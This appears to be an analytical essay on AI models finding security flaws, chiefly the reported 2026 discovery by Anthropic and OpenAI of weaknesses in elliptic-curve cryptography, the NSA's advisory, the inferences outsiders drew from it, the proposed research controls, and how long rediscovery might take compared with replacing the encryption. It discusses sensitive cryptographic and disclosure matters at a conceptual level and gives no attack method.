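The 1.3% figure may well rise, because evidence of an attack often emerges long after a flaw becomes public, and several major bug-hunting programmes started only in April or May, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). The article adds that software makers find many of the flaws themselves. If they repair a flaw before anyone else knows of it, its absence from the list of attacks is a success for AI-assisted defence but weak evidence of what attackers can find.

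The figure does not measure rediscovery in any case, because an attacker who uses a flaw may have found it independently or may have read the announcement and worked backwards from the patch. Of all the flaws that VulnCheck newly confirmed as exploited in the half-year, 23% showed signs of attack on or before the day of publication. If the AI-found flaws followed the same pattern, attackers used only about three of the 14 that early. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Attackers may be getting faster at learning from published flaws and fixes, although other changes could also explain the drop.

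Duplicate reports are an equally poor measure of what attackers know, since attackers do not report the flaws they find. They may never use a new flaw if an older one or a stolen password already works. Attackers and the people who report flaws may also search different software, or the same software with different models.

A maintainer would need to know how many honest researchers and how many attackers are searching to estimate from duplicate reports whether an attacker has also found a flaw. Suppose 100 honest researchers examine a program during an embargo, and on average one of them finds a particular flaw that somebody has already reported. Each researcher then has about a 1% chance of finding it. If attackers search equally well, the chance that at least one of them has found it is about 5% with five attackers and over 99% with 500, but the maintainer would receive the same number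 of duplicate reports in both cases.

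## Encryption weaknesses found by two AI companies in 2026

In autumn 2026 AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had already told the US government, and they are withholding the details. Linux developers can often repair a flaw within days of the first report, but nobody can patch these weaknesses because they lie in the mathematics. The only complete remedy is to replace the affected encryption everywhere, which takes years.

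Press reports later said that the weaknesses affect elliptic-curve cryptography, a kind of public-key encryption invented in the 1980s. It works much like the key agreement that Malcolm Williamson devised at GCHQ, in which each person raises a public number to a secret power. In the elliptic-curve version, each person instead adds a public point on a curve to itself a secret number of times, using a special rule for adding points. An eavesdropper would have to work out the secret number from the resulting point. On P-256, one of the most widely used curves, cryptographers expected this to take about 2^128 steps, or about 11 trillion years on a computer that did a billion billion steps a second.

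Post-quantum cryptography is the replacement for today's public-key methods, which a large enough quantum computer could break if anyone built one. It relies on different mathematics intended to withstand such an attack. NIST, the US standards agency, published the first post-quantum standards in 2024, and governments set deadlines as late as 2035 for switching to them, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

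### From October to the public warning

The main account of the discovery appeared in The New York Times on 7 December. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026), the newspaper reported that Anthropic found the weakness in October and that OpenAI largely replicated the finding in November. But *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), which summarises the same report, says Anthropic had known since "at least October". The Times could not determine how severe the weakness was. Some of its sources said the weakness was more than theoretical and an attack would not need a quantum computer. One said it seemed to affect only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography.

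Both companies say they reported the findings promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Reuters reported in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), carried by Geo News, that Anthropic's AI research on cryptography had been on hold since October and that Google's had almost stopped in November. OpenAI paused too, and Reuters' sources said all three companies had acted at the NSA's request.

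The first public sign came on 30 November, when The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes Chen as fearing that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. Its announcement, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), mentioned "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems", which AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other US government cybersecurity offices told the public that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and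 Microsoft, endorsed the advice the same day. Mowshowitz's *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (2026) cites an Axios report that the warning came sooner than even the AI companies had expected. If Anthropic made its discovery in October, the public learned of it between 32 and 62 days later.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the finding. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

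In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the mathematics and have always been there, and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. They did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They did not explain why they withheld the timelines, but one plausible reason is that a timeline shows how hard the work was. A rival who learned that the search had taken only three days, for example, would be more willing to start one.

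### Whether OpenAI had a hint

The joint statement says the companies found the weaknesses "separately", while the Times reportedly said OpenAI "largely replicated" Anthropic's discovery. Scientists normally replicate a result they already know about, so the second description suggests OpenAI may have had a hint. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI knew there was something to find but never received Anthropic's method.

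OpenAI could have picked up a hint in several ways. Anthropic had shown in July that its models could find new attacks on cryptography. Staff at the two companies may have talked. If the NSA asked OpenAI to be careful with cryptography before OpenAI made its discovery, OpenAI could have inferred that somebody had found something. No public evidence shows that any of these hints led to OpenAI's discovery.

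The timing does not settle the matter either. The two discoveries came at most 60 days apart, if the reported months are right. If two finders had each been equally likely to succeed at any time in the last 40 years, the chance of their succeeding within 60 days of each other would be about 1 in 120. But both companies were using new models. If each could have made the discovery only from the start of July, and was equally likely to do so at any time until the end of November, the chance rises to almost two in three. Two companies whose models improve at the same pace can therefore reach the same result within weeks without any hint.

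The answer matters less for predicting what happens next, because every laboratory in the world now has a hint. They know that an AI model has found a serious weakness and, from press reports, roughly where it is. The useful number is therefore how long a capable laboratory takes to find a weakness it knows exists. The only evidence so far is that OpenAI took 60 days or less, and OpenAI had some of the best models in the world.

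### How outsiders narrowed the secret

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography software for the programming language Go, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) on the day the NSA released its advice. He inferred from the advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the popular curves P-256 and Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

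Valsorda's main clue was a list of algorithms that the NSA had told organisations to check for particularly when recording which ones they use. It included every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521 for the most common uses, which singled out P-256 without naming it. It did not include RSA, and the NSA recommended RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure for some systems that could not switch at once. Valsorda also noticed that the agency now accepted hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously advised against them, so he took the change as a sign of haste. Because the news came from AI companies and nobody had announced a big advance in quantum computers, he concluded that the attack would run on ordinary computers.

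Others thought he had read too much into the list. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, pointed out that the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so he would have expected the same choices with or without a new attack. int08h reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi also objected, noting that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommended algorithms a decade ago. The security developer Matthew Garrett added that the agency usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure (*What do we do with keys?*, Garrett, 2026).

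A simple calculation shows why this objection is strong. Suppose an analyst initially thought there was a 30% chance that the finding concerned 256-bit curves. If the NSA had a 90% chance of publishing the same list with such a finding and an 80% chance without one, the list should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 33%. The acceptance of hybrids was better evidence because it departed from the agency's usual practice, but it indicated only that the NSA was in a hurry.

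People with better sources then commented on the inference. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were over-reading the advice. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), by the security researcher Christopher Soghoian, includes both views. On 3 December Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but he warned that cryptographers may call any method "broken" if it takes clearly less work to defeat than its designers intended. Even if an attack on P-256 were a thousand times faster, the computer in the earlier example would still need 11 billion years.

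Google's actions also hinted at what had been found. Its Chrome team announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities. A company is unlikely to make such a disruptive change without a strong reason, and Google was one of the three that the NSA had asked to pause research. The Times report of 7 December named elliptic-curve cryptography, citing people familiar with the findings.

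The affected family of methods therefore appeared in a major newspaper after five days. If the Times' sources are right, Valsorda inferred the correct family, but the leaks did more than his inference to convince people. Georgy Flerov had similarly inferred a secret bomb project from the absence of fission research in American physics journals, while spies were supplying better evidence. Neither Valsorda's inference nor the leaks revealed the method of attack, which is what an adversary most needs.

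Officials could hardly have avoided giving some clues, because to protect people they had to explain what to replace and what to use meanwhile. Any such advice steers people away from the weakness and so hints at where it is. Broader advice, such as Prince's, reveals less but makes organisations replace encryption that may be sound. The NSA's list was a reasonable compromise, because an administrator could act on it without knowing which item had caused the alarm. Hurst and Valsorda disagreed about the curves, but both recommended adopting hybrids for agreeing on keys as the first step.

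The vague announcement still caused problems. Reuters reported that it set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that are more expensive than planned ones and could disable important systems. He argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the widely mistrusted NSA.

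Some of the mistrust concerns how long the NSA has known. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the agency has known of a weakness since at least 2015, when it stopped recommending P-256. On this theory, it kept quiet to read other people's messages and gave a warning only when AI models showed that others could find the weakness too. The NSA had already kept one code-breaking method from the public for about 16 years. But an agency that protects top-secret material has good reason to prefer larger curves even if it knows of no weakness, and Whitehouse called the discovery new. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. If it did, it must have decided whether to tell anyone, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to govern such decisions.

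### Why Anthropic published its other attacks

A few months earlier, on 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described another attack. The company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US post-quantum standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The model found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

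The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Cutting the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. CyberScoop reports that HAWK's keys would have to double in size to compensate, which would remove much of its appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

No product in use depended on HAWK, so publishing the attack put nobody's messages at risk. Keeping it secret would have been dangerous, because NIST might have approved HAWK. Rejecting a method before anyone uses it fully solves the problem, and publishing the attack is the quickest way to get it rejected. But once millions of devices use a method, attackers can learn about the weakness from the publication years before the last device is replaced.

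In the same July article, Anthropic described a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, but the attack works only on versions with fewer rounds than people use, so attackers cannot use it against real messages. Researchers publish such results to measure how much safety margin is left.

The lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November are a similar case. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the main post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems that are hard to solve. Some software already uses these standards. Outside cryptographers found the results interesting but judged that they did not threaten any encryption in use, and NIST said it remained confident in its standards. Valsorda found the papers reassuring because they suggested that AI companies had examined the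 new standards and found nothing worse.

Anthropic published attacks on methods that nobody used and attacks too weak to harm anyone, and withheld a finding that might lead to a practical attack on a widely used method. The rule these choices suggest seems sound, but it depends on judging correctly how far an attack can be improved, because a published theoretical attack cannot be withdrawn if someone else makes it practical a year later.

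The lattice papers also caused confusion because they appeared two days before the NSA's warning, and many people thought they had prompted it. Soghoian notes that NIST's statement of 3 December seemed to address only the published papers, not the secret findings. The two companies did not say until 5 December that the papers and the secret findings were unrelated.

### The NSA's proposed controls

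According to Reuters, the NSA has sent AI companies proposals for controlling such research. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Companies would have to limit customers' ability to use AI to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, or who would enforce them. The Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to confine further research to small teams that work closely with the agency, but one US official said the agency did not believe it had the legal authority to impose binding restrictions.

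Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that these would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s. After failing to get a law in the late 1970s, the NSA settled for asking academics to submit their papers voluntarily.

Officials worry about theft as well as rediscovery. According to Axios, as quoted by Mowshowitz, some fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Axios also reported that the companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption, according to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026). The NSA denies that it is "slowing down advances in technology" and says it is helping the companies defend against the threat while research continues.

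On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

But in their joint statement, the companies also cited an argument against slowing down. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would freely do the work that Americans could not.

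Soghoian and Goldwasser are right that the United States cannot keep such discoveries to itself forever, but even a temporary delay is useful, so there is still a case for keeping the present finding secret. Theirs is a stronger argument against pausing the search for further weaknesses. The NSA is telling some organisations to rely on RSA or P-384 for now, and AI researchers could help find out whether these are still safe. If a foreign laboratory finds first that they are not, it will have no reason to warn anyone.

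A pause does leave less to steal, but better protection for the results would reduce the risk of theft without stopping the research. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones.

Clearances would also cause difficulty, because American AI companies employ experts from all over the world. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and forbid them to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions or give the research to Americans, and the defensive effort would lose some of the people best able to help.

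Giving the NSA a first look at encryption weaknesses could work like coordinated disclosure if the agency had to warn the makers of affected systems by a fixed date. Without a deadline, the arrangement would be easy to abuse, because the NSA also intercepts foreign communications and could benefit from leaving a weakness in place. Setting a deadline and giving a civilian agency such as NIST a say would reduce that conflict of interest.

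### Rediscovery against replacement

Foreign laboratories may well find the same weakness soon, but nobody can say how soon. The strongest evidence is that two companies found it within about two months, after mathematicians had apparently missed it for 40 years. If China's models are 90 days behind, a Chinese laboratory would have a model as capable as Anthropic's by the end of January 2027. The British tests of hacking ability suggested a lag of four to seven months, which would move that date to between February and May.

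These dates mark only when a rival could start a serious search. Both estimates are for general or hacking ability, and a model may lag further behind in the mathematics this discovery required. A laboratory must also choose to look in the right place, which the public hints make much easier, and pay for the computing. US officials reportedly expect that China might need enormous computing resources.

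Replacing encryption takes much longer for most organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated its advice that organisations with valuable data or critical systems should finish the most important work by 1 January 2031. The table shows the chance that nobody else will have found the weakness by each date, counting from 5 December 2026 and assuming a constant rediscovery rate.

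| Chance that others find it within a year | Still undiscovered at the end of June 2027 | Still undiscovered at the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, as for zero-days before AI | 97% | 79% |
| 50% | 68% | 6% |
| 90% | 27% | Less than 0.1% |

If the chance of rediscovery is 50% each year, the two companies would probably finish in time, but an organisation that followed the British timetable almost certainly would not. The actual chance will probably rise as foreign models improve, which makes the later date even riskier.

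Official deadlines may also be optimistic. Hurst gives the example of DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address system against forged answers. The US government told its agencies to adopt it by December 2009, and nearly 17 years later NIST can still find federal domains without it. Some equipment may be impossible to update without a new circuit board, so Hurst advises buyers to ask about this before they sign the next contract.

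Someone who rediscovers the weakness must still build a working attack and choose targets, which gives organisations more time to protect themselves. Whitehouse told reporters that there was no current concern about criminals using AI to carry out such an attack, and that it would "continue to be the domain of national security". If he is right, a small business can reasonably take several years to protect itself, but a foreign ministry or a defence contractor cannot. Secrecy is also least reliable against rival states, the adversaries who matter most here, because they have the experts and computers to repeat the discovery.

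Signatures and secret messages need different treatment. An attacker who can forge signatures can impersonate a trusted website or send out a false software update, but only while computers still accept the old signatures. Adding a new method does not protect computers that still accept the old one, so organisations have to remove the old method completely. They can do this only when everything that depends on it has changed.

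Messages have to stay secret after they are sent, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to read later. Suppose a ministry replaces its encryption by the start of 2031 and its messages remain sensitive for ten years. Its enemies would then have to not learn of the weakness until 2041. Even at a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance of that is only about 44%. The ministry can improve its chances by switching its most sensitive communications to hybrids now, before it deals with signatures.

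New encryption cannot protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, so only continued secrecy about how to break the old encryption can keep it safe. According to the Times, US officials fear that China could eventually decrypt data it has stolen over the past 15 years or so. If decryption were delayed by a few years, old negotiating positions and troop movements would be nearly worthless, but an informant's name could still endanger that person decades later.
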